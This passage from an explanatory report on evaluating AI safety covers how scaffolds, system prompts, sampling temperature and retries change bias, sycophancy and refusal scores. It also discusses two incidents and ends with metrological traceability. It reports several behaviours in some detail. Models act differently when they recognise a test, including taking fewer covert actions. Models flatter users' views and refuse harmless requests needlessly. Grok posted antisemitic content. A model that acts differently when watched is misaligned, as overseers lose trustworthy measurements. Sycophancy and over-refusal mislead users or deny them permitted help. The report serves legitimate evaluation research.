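
In ReAct (from "reasoning" and "acting"), the model writes down a thought, chooses an action such as a search, reads the result and repeats the cycle, up to five times in Gringras's version. Gringras provided only a calculator, a scratchpad and a search of the prompt. A model might search the prompt for "hard", find only the question, and answer C. The models used a tool in only about a quarter of the logged runs. In the rest, ReAct amounted to a single call with extra instructions, so a small effect would be unsurprising and would be weak evidence about agents that search the web.

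In multi-agent review, the model answers, and a second call prompts the same model to act as a critic and look for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content. The first agent may revise its answer once. If it had picked B, the critic would probably object.

In map-reduce, one call breaks the question into sub-questions, separate "worker" calls answer them, and a final "reducer" call combines the answers. Each worker receives only its own sub-question. Suppose one of these is "Which age group tends to find banking apps hard to use?" That worker has neither the story nor option C, and will probably answer "older people". The reducer gets the original question and its options, but it also gets the worker's confident-sounding answer, which points towards B.

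### What the scaffolds did to the scores

Gringras tested the February 2026 versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. Gringras preregistered the study, publishing the hypotheses and main tests before collecting the data, but later added Mistral and replaced the original sycophancy questions because they turned out to test facts about AI. The analysis included 60,112 of the 62,808 runs. Most of the excluded runs were 2,000 sycophancy runs that Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered instead of Gemini 3 Pro.

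The table gives the share of safe answers under direct prompting and the change under each scaffold, in percentage points. The changes for individual benchmarks use only cases with a result in both setups, so they can differ slightly from the raw differences.

| Benchmark | A safe answer | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | is correct and not a stereotype | 90.8% | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
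| TruthfulQA | is true, not a popular misconception | 83.5% | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | refuses harmful requests, helps with harmless ones | 74.5% | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| Sycophancy | resists the user's stated opinion | 33.8% | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| All four pooled | | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

For ReAct and multi-agent review, the pooled change lies within ±2 pp, the margin Gringras set in advance for calling two setups equivalent. This result applies to this mix of benchmarks. Multi-agent review lowered BBQ scores by 7.6 pp and raised TruthfulQA scores by 4.1 pp, and most of this cancels out in the pooled figure. Only four of the 12 scaffold-benchmark combinations pass the same equivalence test individually.

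The BBQ loss under multi-agent review looks more like excess caution than prejudice. Some BBQ questions do contain the answer. If the story said that the 70-year-old couldn't log in, B would be correct, but a critic looking for bias might still push the model towards C. Accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions that contain the answer and rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on the ambiguous ones.

For map-reduce, Gringras also reports the number needed to harm (NNH), a measure from medicine. It is the number of cases that have to go through the scaffold, on average, to produce one more unsafe answer than direct prompting would:

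$$\text{NNH} = \frac{1}{|\text{change in the safe rate}|} = \frac{1}{0.073} \approx 14$$

The number needed to harm (NNH) is easy to grasp, but it depends on the mix of benchmarks. On TruthfulQA alone it is 5. If each benchmark counted equally, the change would be about −5.2 pp and the NNH about 19. On XSTest and OR-Bench the combined score went up, so there is no harm to count. Three quarters of those prompts are harmless, and part of the gain came from models refusing them less often (GPT-5.2's rate of needless refusals fell from 57.1% to 37.1%). But Llama 4's refusals of the harmful prompts also fell, from 94.4% to 83.2%, which a developer who reported only the combined score could miss.

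Gringras wrote the pipeline mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the tested models, so its prompts and its rules for extracting answers may suit that model. Excluding Opus from the analysis shrinks the map-reduce effect to −5.6 pp, which is still clear, and the small effects of the other two scaffolds are no longer statistically significant. The code is public, and a replication on a pipeline built with another model would give better evidence about this bias than any reanalysis of these runs.

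### Where the answer options went

To find out what the workers saw, Gringras logged every call in 150 map-reduce runs and searched the inputs for answer options. Options appeared in 75 of the 150 inputs to the splitting call, and most of the other questions had none to begin with. They appeared in none of the 150 inputs to the first worker, three of 148 to the second and five of 125 to the third. Gringras reports the share for workers as 0 to 4%. Leaving out the questions that never had options would roughly double that share, to at most about 8%.

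Gringras then built an option-preserving variant, which adds the options to every worker's prompt with a note to consider them. Five models answered the same 200 questions, half from BBQ and half from TruthfulQA:

| Model | Safe answers, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
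| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

The five models gave 173 fewer safe answers in total under map-reduce, and restoring the options recovered 103 of them, or about 60%. Losing the options therefore probably explains more than half of the drop on these two benchmarks. The estimate is rough because the note also changed the workers' instructions and the variant ran separately from the other two setups. It also doesn't explain Llama's loss of 15 answers.

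"Map-reduce", like "4-bit", can refer to different methods. In the version from the software library LangChain, the workers also see the original question. On 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek, this version lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points, compared with 28 for Gringras's version.

The wording of a scaffold's internal prompts can matter as much as its structure. Gringras also ran 300 BBQ and 300 TruthfulQA questions through chains that made the same four calls and differed only in their instructions. With minimal instructions, BBQ accuracy stayed within 4 pp of direct prompting for every model. Aggressive instructions to check for bias lowered BBQ accuracy for all six models, by 2.3 pp for Opus and 22.0 pp for Mistral. Aggressive instructions to check for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA scores for all six, by up to 18.7 pp. An evaluator who reports only "a four-step review chain" therefore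 omits the instructions that changed the scores.

### The same question with and without options

If a scaffold can strip the options from a question by accident, it helps to know what happens when an evaluator removes them on purpose. Gringras wrote 220 questions in two versions, multiple-choice and open-ended, and gave both to five models:

| Questions | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Gap (pp) |
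|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (70) | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA (30) | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ (60) | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI (10) | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU, general knowledge (50) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Answer format alone is associated with a difference of about 5 to 20 percentage points on the safety questions, and it can change which model scores highest. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 led Opus 57.1% to 42.1% in multiple-choice form, but Opus led 75.0% to 60.0% in open-ended form.

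The gap reflects differences in scoring as well as format, though. A program read the letters in the multiple-choice version, while a language model judged the open answers. A lenient judge would raise the open-ended scores even if the models behaved identically. The drop on MMLU suggests that the judge wasn't lenient on every benchmark, but it used separate grading instructions for each one, so it could still have been lenient on sycophancy. (The section on uncertainty budgets covers judge errors.) Some of the question sets are also very small. The set on facts about AI has only ten questions, and its interval runs from −16 to +15 pp.

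Open-ended BBQ questions scored higher than multiple-choice ones, yet map-reduce, which hides the options from the workers, lowered BBQ scores. The most likely explanation is that map-reduce workers lose the story as well as the options. In the open-ended version of the bank question, the model still reads the whole story and can reply that the story doesn't say, whereas a worker asked which age group struggles with apps has no story to check. In the format experiment, Gringras also ran a scaffold in which three workers each saw the full question and a fourth call combined their answers. It made almost no difference, with 772 of 1,100 multiple-choice answers right or safe both with and without it. Extra calls do little harm by themselves, as long as each one gets the full question.

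The developer's refusal test is already open-ended, so none of these gaps apply to its 95% score. They matter for the bias and truthfulness scores a developer may report alongside it, which usually come from multiple-choice tests.

### Averages that conceal opposite changes

Sycophancy is the clearest case of a misleading average. In these questions, a person introduces themselves, often with their political views, and then asks for an opinion. Under map-reduce, the pooled share of answers that resisted the user's view rose only from 33.8% to 34.2%, but Opus's share fell from 49.0% to 32.2% and Llama 4's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%.

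Gringras found a possible reason in the sub-questions, which sometimes included the person's views and sometimes left them out. The splitting call copied the views in for 50% of the questions with Opus and 26% with Llama. Opus resisted the views in 18.7% of cases when the sub-questions included them and 46.0% when they didn't. Llama's figures were 12.4% and 35.8%. This analysis was unplanned, and the views may be harder to leave out of the questions that most invite flattery. An easy way to test whether the copied views are the cause would be to delete them from the sub-questions and run the reducer again.

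Gringras also calculated how much of the variation in all 60,112 verdicts each factor explains. The choice of benchmark explains 15.1% and the choice of scaffold 0.5%, about 33 times less. A reader could easily conclude that scaffolds don't matter, but the 0.5% already contains the 7.3 pp drop. Each verdict is a 0 or a 1, and about 73.7% are safe, so the total variance is 0.737 × 0.263 ≈ 0.194. The four setups have pooled rates of 75.9%, 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6%, and the variance of those four numbers is about 0.00086. Dividing gives

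$$\frac{0.00086}{0.194} \approx 0.4\%$$

which is close to Gringras's more careful figure. Most of the variance in single yes-or-no verdicts lies between individual questions and answers, so even a shift that would worry any deployer takes up a tiny share.

The share for scaffolds also reflects only their average effect. If one model falls by 16.8 pp and another rises by 18.8 pp, their average change is +1 pp, and the changes show up in the interactions between model, scaffold and benchmark instead. For DeepSeek on TruthfulQA, the best and worst setups were 47.5 pp apart. The 15.1% for benchmarks is mostly because these sycophancy questions are much harder to pass than the BBQ ones. A different choice of benchmarks could shrink that share without making scaffolds any more dangerous.

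### Can one number rank the models?

A buyer might average everything into a single safety score per model. Whether the resulting differences between models would survive a new set of scaffolds and benchmarks is a question for generalizability theory, a branch of psychometrics. Its coefficient is

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{model}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{model}}$ is the variance of the models' true averages over all comparable scaffolds and benchmarks, and $\sigma^2_{\text{error}}$ is the variance due to using these particular ones. $G$ ranges from 0, where none of the differences between models would persist with other comparable scaffolds and benchmarks, to 1, where all of them would.

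Gringras estimates $G$ at 0.251 and $\sigma^2_{\text{model}}$ at about 0.00069, so the models' true averages have a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points. These estimates imply an error standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points, so a model's average would typically vary more with the choice of tests than true averages vary between models.

This estimate is unreliable. Its 95% interval runs from 0 (worthless) to 0.879 (very good), and only five models had complete data. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raises the estimate to 0.58, and using the data from before the exclusions lowers it to zero. Gringras reasonably concludes that these results can't justify basing a deployment decision on one composite score, but they also don't show that every composite score is useless.

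### Getting the most out of a model

All four benchmarks are proxies, covering bias, truthfulness, flattery and refusals. None of the runs tested whether a model could break into a network or help someone make a weapon. The scaffolds couldn't send a message or move money, so the runs also didn't test whether an agent with such tools would take harmful actions.

Tests of dangerous capabilities depend on capability elicitation, because evaluators often want to know the most a system could do for a determined attacker. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists the usual techniques: prompts that encourage planning, tools such as a command line, choosing the best of several answers, scaffolds, and groups of model instances that criticize each other. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold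 increase in training compute would.

Evaluators who try to elicit a model's capabilities have to decide which failures count. In guidelines for evaluators, the research non-profit METR (2024) separated spurious failures, which have an easy and general fix, from real ones. If a bug cuts off the task instructions, the evaluator should fix it and run the task again. If the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical point, and honest attempts to improve the model's performance on practice tasks didn't help, the failure is real. METR called the guidelines informed guesses because it had not yet run a full evaluation with them.

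METR lists refusals on ethical grounds as spurious failures because a little further training would probably remove them. In a dangerous-capability test of the same model, the refusals that make up the developer's 95% would therefore be faults to repair. Neither test is wrong, since the developer's test measures how the model responds to harmful requests, while the dangerous-capability test measures what it could do for someone who had got past the refusals.

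### A common scaffold or the best one

Evaluators who want to compare models have good reason to use the same scaffold for all of them. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) runs every model on its coding leaderboard in a plain command-line scaffold instead of the developers' own, "to ensure a fair comparison" (*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*). AISI also uses a simple scaffold when it tracks hacking skills over time, and it limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). AISI knows that this understates what the models can do, but without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that it couldn't calculate how long a task they can handle.

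A shared setup isn't neutral, however. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8% of tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and newer models made better use of the extra tokens than older ones. A fixed limit therefore holds back newer models more, and a trend drawn through the limited scores probably understates progress. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) also found a fortyfold difference in token use between scaffolds whose pass rates differed by at most 8 percentage points, so a limit that is generous for one scaffold may stop another before it finishes.

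A poor shared scaffold can also hide most of what a model can do. Princeton's HAL leaderboard includes CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers. Its *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* page lists scores of 33.3% with a general-purpose scaffold and 42.2% with one made for the benchmark. Its *Claude Code* page lists 77.8% for the same model with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding scaffold. According to the leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page, Claude Code's lead over the benchmark's own scaffold grew after manual scoring fixed a few grading errors, and the team declared the benchmark solved. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports smaller differences between scaffolds on a popular test of software repairs, up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

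It would be natural to conclude that evaluators should always use the developer's scaffold. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested that idea. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. METR compared the developers' scaffolds with its own by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the results at random many times and checking which scaffold comes out ahead:

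| Model | Developer's scaffold | METR's scaffold | Samples in which the developer's scaffold won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | ReAct | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | Codex | Triframe | 14.5% |

For Opus 4.5, neither scaffold clearly did better. For GPT-5, the developer's scaffold looks slightly worse, though the difference isn't statistically significant. METR worried that Claude Code might need more tokens, but raising its budget from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the preliminary result. A better explanation may be that developers build these scaffolds for people who check in on the work, while METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, even though there was no user to reply.

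Claude Code nearly doubled Opus 4.5's score on one benchmark and made no visible difference on another. How much a scaffold helps depends on the tasks, the model and the scaffold it is compared with. METR's preliminary results suggest that, on the same test, Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct than with Triframe and GPT-5 does better with Triframe, so using either scaffold for both models would have put one of them at a disadvantage.

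Tuning a scaffold for each model risks what Epoch AI calls hill-climbing, where the evaluator keeps adjusting the scaffold until the score rises and ends up with one that fits those particular questions. To guard against this, METR chooses and adjusts the scaffold on a small development set and then runs the model on a separate, larger test set, as described in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The split also removes the bias that comes from trying several scaffolds and reporting the highest score. Under METR's guidelines, a much higher score on the development set than on the test set is a sign of overfitting.

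A common scaffold estimates the measurand $\theta(c)$ at the same $c$ for every model, while a tuned scaffold gives a lower bound on the best result that effort can elicit. An evaluator with enough money can report both, as AISI in effect does. It keeps the limit of 2.5 million tokens for its trend line, but allows up to 100 million when it tests whether a model can carry out a complete attack on a simulated company network. AISI expects that even more tokens would improve the results further.

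## System prompts, sampling settings and signs of being tested

A deployer can rewrite a paragraph of instructions or raise the temperature in a minute, and either can be enough to change how a model behaves, even without a scaffold.

Most providers accept the system prompt separately from the user's message. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) sent the same two-sentence system prompt to 19 models and had to use three mechanisms: a "system" parameter for Anthropic, a list of text blocks for Amazon, and a first message with the role "system" for OpenRouter. With all three, the model receives the system prompt and the user's message in the same sequence of tokens, and the system prompt carries more authority only because of how the developer trained the model.

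The app company's prompt will rarely appear in a published evaluation. The developer usually runs its tests before the company has written the prompt, and every other customer writes a different one. Researchers who compare models want the same text for all of them, so they tend to use a neutral sentence or nothing. Even then, the inputs can differ. Kaya found that the template for Qwen2.5 adds a default system prompt and the one for Llama inserts the current date, so the input for the same Llama test changes from day to day unless the evaluator fixes the date.

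### What the instructions change

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same requests under 72 system prompts. The system prompts covered eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or asking for clarification, each written at three levels of detail, with three wordings per level. Ten of the models received 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests under every system prompt.

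If a prompt makes a model refuse more harmful requests, the model may be telling them apart from harmless ones better, or it may be refusing more of everything. Signal detection theory separates the two. Let $H$ be the share of harmful requests refused, $F$ the share of harmless requests refused, and $z$ the function that converts a share into a position on a bell curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1). Then

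$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, and a lower $c$ means more refusals of both kinds.

The system prompts mostly changed $c$, which averaged 0.553 under the "answer" prompts and 0.302 under the "refuse" prompts. All 13 models had a lower $c$ under the "refuse" prompts. The differences in $d'$ were small and varied from model to model. It averaged 2.46 under the "answer" prompts and 2.25 under prompts about sticking to the evidence. More detailed instructions also lowered $c$ without significantly changing $d'$.

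With $d'$ held at 2.37, about the overall average, these values of $c$ imply that a typical model refuses 74% of harmful requests and 4% of harmless ones under an "answer" prompt. Under a "refuse" prompt, it refuses 81% of harmful requests and 7% of harmless ones. A developer who tested only harmful requests would see an improvement of 7 percentage points and miss the rise in needless refusals.

The judge in this experiment was a small model that saw only the responses. It agreed with a human rater on 72 of 105 labels, including 18 of the 21 that the human called refusals. The three frontier models answered only 28 to 30 requests per system prompt in this analysis, so their individual scores mean little. Each system prompt also expressed only one priority, whereas a real one might combine instructions for caution, brevity and a cheerful tone.

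A system prompt that contains useful information about the task can make a model better at telling harmful inputs from harmless ones. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) tested 11 models as email agents that either followed or blocked the links in 2,000 synthetic emails, half of them phishing. With a prompt that put security first, the models on average let through 7% of the phishing emails but blocked 57% of the legitimate ones. With a prompt that put efficiency first, they let through 55% and blocked 26%. GPT-4o-mini let through from under 1% to 97% of the phishing emails, depending on the prompt.

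Those prompts also varied the wording of the task in the user's message, so Litvak separated the two on a pair of Gemini models. For Gemini 3 Flash, the shares of phishing emails blocked were:

| | Neutral task wording | Security-minded task wording |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral system prompt | 52.8% | 67.4% |
| Security-minded system prompt | 98.5% | 85.7% |

Litvak reports an average effect of 32.0 percentage points for the system prompt and 0.9 points for the task wording. The task wording's average effect is small because a 14.6-point gain under one system prompt nearly cancels out a 12.8-point loss under the other. An evaluator therefore has to test system prompts and task wordings in combination.

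Litvak then wrote a prompt that told the model to check whether the sender's domain matched the link's domain. GPT-4o-mini now blocked 93.7% of the phishing emails and only 3.8% of the legitimate ones. But the domains matched in 98.4% of the legitimate emails in this collection. With the same prompt, the model blocked only 30.1% of the phishing emails whose senders had registered a matching domain, and it blocked 72% of a separate set of legitimate emails with mismatched domains. The prompt's performance depended heavily on the population of emails, so a score for it needs both $c$ (here, the configuration) and $D$ in its definition.

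Changing the system prompt barely affects how often some services refuse requests. On 36 biology requests, four alternative prompts moved the refusal rates of two Anthropic models by at most 6.7 percentage points, and those of three other companies' models by 26.7 to 86.7 points. Weidener and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's refusals come more from its serving stack than from the model weights, because the refusals look like a small set of fixed templates. A filter that checks only the request would explain the stable refusal rates, although consistent training could too.

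### Two incidents

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes a statement in which xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the bot, "independent of the underlying language model". The update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, according to the thread quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, and stayed active for 16 hours. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* lists some of the update's instructions, including a description of Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The update also made Grok draw on X users' posts, including extremist ones. xAI paused the bot's public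 replies on the evening of July 8, removed the code and published the new system prompt.

On this account, a safety test of the weights on July 6 would still have been valid for the same weights on July 8, but useless to anyone reading Grok's posts. The account comes from xAI, which has some reason to blame an update rather than the model. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had already changed Grok's public instructions over the July 4 weekend, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims, and thinks that Grok's training probably also contributed. Both explanations can be true, since the effect of an instruction depends on the weights that process it. Another model given the same text might only have been rude.

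The second incident concerns coding quality, and its evidence is more detailed. Users of Claude Code complained in March and April 2026 that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

1. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. It reversed this on April 7.
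2. On March 26, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. It fixed this on April 10.
3. On April 16, it added length limits to the system prompt, including a limit of 25 words between tool calls. It removed them on April 20.

According to the account, then, a prompt, a default setting and a bug were to blame. None of the three changes altered the weights or affected the API, through which outside programs call the model, so an evaluator who tested the models through the API would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic had tested the length limits for several weeks without seeing a regression. When it later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

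### Temperature and seed

Temperature is another default that a deployer can change without touching the weights. The seed is the number that starts the random generator an engine uses to pick tokens, and on a fully repeatable system, the same seed gives the same answer. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four models at four temperatures, with five seeds each and no system prompt. A language model labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial help or compliance. The table shows the share of requests whose label changed at least once among the five seeds:

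| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Over all 20 runs, between 18% and 28% of the requests changed label, depending on the model. Many of these switched between refusal and partial help. Counting partial help as refusal cuts the average share that changed from 24.9% to 11.4%.

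The seed has no effect at temperature 0, so the label changes in the first row must come from rounding on a busy server or from the judge. For Qwen2.5, at least 9 of the 81 changes came from the judge, which gave different labels to identical text. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) found no label changes at temperature 0, even though 98% of DeepSeek-V3's repeated answers differed in wording. The choice of requests may explain some of the disagreement between the studies. About nine in ten of Larsen's copyright requests had unstable labels, compared with roughly one in five hacking requests, and reasonable people also disagree about whether quoting a page of a novel is harmful.

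Sampling noise can be as large as the effect an evaluator is looking for. In Kaya's forced-start test, two sampled runs of the same Llama-3.2-3B weights got different verdicts on 18.9% of the requests. A run of the original weights and a run of the 4-bit build differed on 19.4%. An evaluator who compared only one run of each could easily have mistaken nearly all of those differences for effects of quantization.

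A higher temperature doesn't always raise the average rate of harmful answers. Larsen's models complied least often at temperature 1.0, perhaps because some of their answers became incoherent. Prasad and Pal tested nine models at every combination of three precisions and six temperatures, collecting about 322,000 responses. At 4 bits, the attack success rate stayed the same or fell for seven of the nine models, but it rose from 18.5% to 36.0% for SmolLM3-3B, the weakest to begin with. Temperature mostly affected stability. For vulnerable models, the share of decisions that flipped reached 53.0% at temperature 1.0, even where the average attack success rate changed only modestly. Lower precision and higher temperature did not systematically worsen each other's effects, which helps evaluators who can't test every combination.

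Other models do become less safe on average at higher temperatures. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 always made the Llama-based models more harmful but had no discernible effect on the Mistral-based ones. It is safest to test at the temperature the app will use.

### One attempt or twenty

Unstable refusals matter most when a user can try again. Suppose the phone app refuses a request 95% of the time and each attempt is independent. The chance that it answers at least once in 20 attempts is

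$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 1 - 0.36 = 64\%$$

The refusal rate per attempt and the refusal rate per user who retries are therefore different quantities, here 95% and 36%. To keep the chance of an answer within 20 attempts to 5%, the app would have to refuse 99.7% of attempts.

For a whole set of requests, let $r(x)$ be the probability that the system refuses request $x$ on one attempt. The share of requests that it answers at least once in 20 attempts is

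$$1 - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[r(x)^{20}\big]$$

If every request has the same $r(x)$ of 95%, this is again 64%, and it is lower if the same failures are concentrated on fewer requests. Larsen's data show how large the difference can be. About 6% of all responses complied. With an equal risk for every request, about 72% of the 3,504 pairs of a request and a model should have produced at least one compliant answer in 20 runs, but only 454 of them did, or 13%. (The runs covered four temperatures, so they weren't 20 attempts at one setting.)

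Although this result is reassuring for most requests, it is alarming for the rest. Among the 454 pairs, the median expected number of attempts before the model complied was only two.

An evaluator can't estimate the second measurand from one run per prompt. Larsen recommends one to ten runs, depending on the temperature, but chose these numbers to make the majority label reliable. That label is the wrong target for a persistent user, because a request that the model refuses 19 times out of 20 is labeled a refusal even though the user can get an answer by repeating it.

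Persistent users also reword their requests. *Single Canonical Prompts* worded each request in five ways and counted the requests that got an unsafe answer to at least one wording. The count was 1.3 to 2.2 times as high as with the standard wording alone, whereas sending the standard wording five times at temperature 0 did not raise the count.

### When a model recognizes the test

Even if an evaluator copies the app's system prompt and temperature, the model may still recognize that it is being tested. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish an evaluation from real use. If the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, the evaluation changes the behavior it is meant to measure.

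Suppose a model recognizes half of the test prompts as tests and refuses 99% of those, but refuses only 91% of similar prompts that it takes for real. Its refusal rate on the test is therefore 95%. If the model takes every request in the app for real, its refusal rate on similar prompts there is 91%, and running more test prompts won't reveal the gap.

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reviews the three main ways researchers look for this awareness. They can show a model transcripts and ask which ones come from tests, which frontier models identify much better than chance. They can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Or they can search the model's written reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a benchmark", which researchers call verbalized awareness. Models that make such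 remarks tend to refuse more and get higher safety scores.

That correlation is weak evidence that awareness of being tested causes refusals. A crude request for bomb instructions looks like a test item and is also obviously harmful, so a model might write that it is being tested but refuse because the request is harmful. To separate the two effects, researchers have to change the model's awareness while keeping the request the same.

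*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes conflicting results from such experiments. Aranguri and Bloom found that verbalized awareness of being tested raised the refusal rate of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 on the FORTRESS benchmark. Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about being tested made models take fewer covert actions, so some of the apparent benefit of training against scheming may have come from models noticing the test. But Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found little effect on benchmark behaviour, both when they wrote remarks about being tested into the reasoning of open-weight models and when they compared the models' own answers with and without such remarks.

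The third result is a good reason not to discount a safety score just because the model mentioned a test. But it doesn't show that awareness is harmless, because a model may recognize a test without writing about it, and editing the written reasoning wouldn't remove that recognition. Researchers have fine-tuned models on invented documents about how evaluations work, and those models then scored as safer on safety benchmarks without ever mentioning a test.

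Steering adds a chosen pattern to the model's activations while it runs, so it doesn't rely on the written reasoning. When Abdelnabi and Salem used it to shift models' awareness of being tested, the models' compliance with harmful requests changed. But the effects differed in size and direction between models, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), so there is no standard correction to apply to a score. Steering also requires access to the weights and may affect more than the model's awareness of being tested.

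An evaluator without that access could send the same harmful requests twice, once on their own and once in a realistic session with the app's prompt and some conversation history. The second version probably looks less like a test. But if the refusal rate fell, the evaluator couldn't tell whether the cause was the session's closer resemblance to real use or the app's instructions.

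## Traceability: linking a score to a reference

A cloud host that serves the developer's model wants to quote the developer's 95% refusal rate without repeating the full test. Laboratories have the same problem, since almost none of their instruments have been compared directly with the definition of the unit they measure in. They rely instead on a chain of calibrations. Each calibration compares an instrument or standard with a better-known one and records the difference and its uncertainty. JCGM's *2.41 metrological traceability* defines a result as traceable if a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations" links it to a stated reference, with each calibration adding to the uncertainty.

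People also use "traceability" to mean a record of where something came from. A log with the hash of the weights, the engine version and the name of the judge provides traceability in that everyday sense. A metrologist would want the log too, but would also ask what reference, if any, the 95% had been compared with.

### From a shop scale to the kilogram

Suppose a grocer's scale shows 1 kg of apples. For a typical scale that weighs up to 15 kg, OIML (2006) allows an error of 1 g at that load when an inspector first checks it. The inspector uses a 1 kg weight, a laboratory has compared that weight with a better one, and so on up. OIML's *Weights of classes E1, E2, F1, F2, M1, M1–2, M2, M2–3* (2004) sets the permitted error for each class of weight, and requires the laboratory to know the weight's mass with an uncertainty (roughly a 95% range) of at most a third of that error. One possible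 chain looks like this:

| Link | Permitted error at 1 kg (mg) | Largest allowed uncertainty (mg) |
|---|---|---|
| Shop scale | 1,000 | |
| Class M1 weight | 50 | 17 |
| Class F2 weight | 16 | 5.3 |
| Class F1 weight | 5 | 1.7 |
| Class E2 weight | 1.6 | 0.53 |
| Class E1 weight | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| International value of the kilogram | | 0.04 |

From E1 to M1, each class is about three times as coarse as the one above it. Independent uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If a weighing has an uncertainty of $u$ and the reference weight brings in another $u/3$, the total is

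$$\sqrt{u^2 + (u/3)^2} \approx 1.05\,u$$

The inherited uncertainty therefore adds only about 5% at each step. A long chain works as long as each reference is clearly better than the item compared with it.

Even the kilogram, at the top of the chain for mass, depends partly on an agreement about how to average measurements and how fast to change the accepted value. Since 2019 a fixed value of the Planck constant has defined the kilogram, according to NIST's *Calibration of Mass Standards*. Laboratories turn that definition into a mass with difficult experiments, and the results don't quite agree. Ten institutes took part in the latest comparison, organized by BIPM, the International Bureau of Weights and Measures. The last three comparisons put the old metal prototype at 18.8, 15.2 and 10.7 micrograms below 1 kg, an average of 14.9. But *Calculation of the Consensus Value for the Kilogram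 2026* (2026), from CCM, the international committee for mass, limits each change to 5 micrograms to keep the scale stable. The previous value was 7 micrograms below 1 kg, so since March 1, 2026 laboratories have used 12. The difference between 12 and the average of 14.9 is well within the stated standard uncertainty of 20 micrograms.

### The links a safety score would need

A refusal rate is a ratio of counts, and counting needs a reference too. Possolo, Bruce and Watters (2021), in *Metrological Traceability Frequently Asked Questions and NIST Policy*, explain that a count depends on two standards, the whole numbers and a definition of what to count. In their example, a technician finds 63 neutrophils (a type of white blood cell) among 100 white cells. Neutrophils vary, so the definition might be a varied collection of images with descriptions, and the technician might report 63 give or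 take 8.

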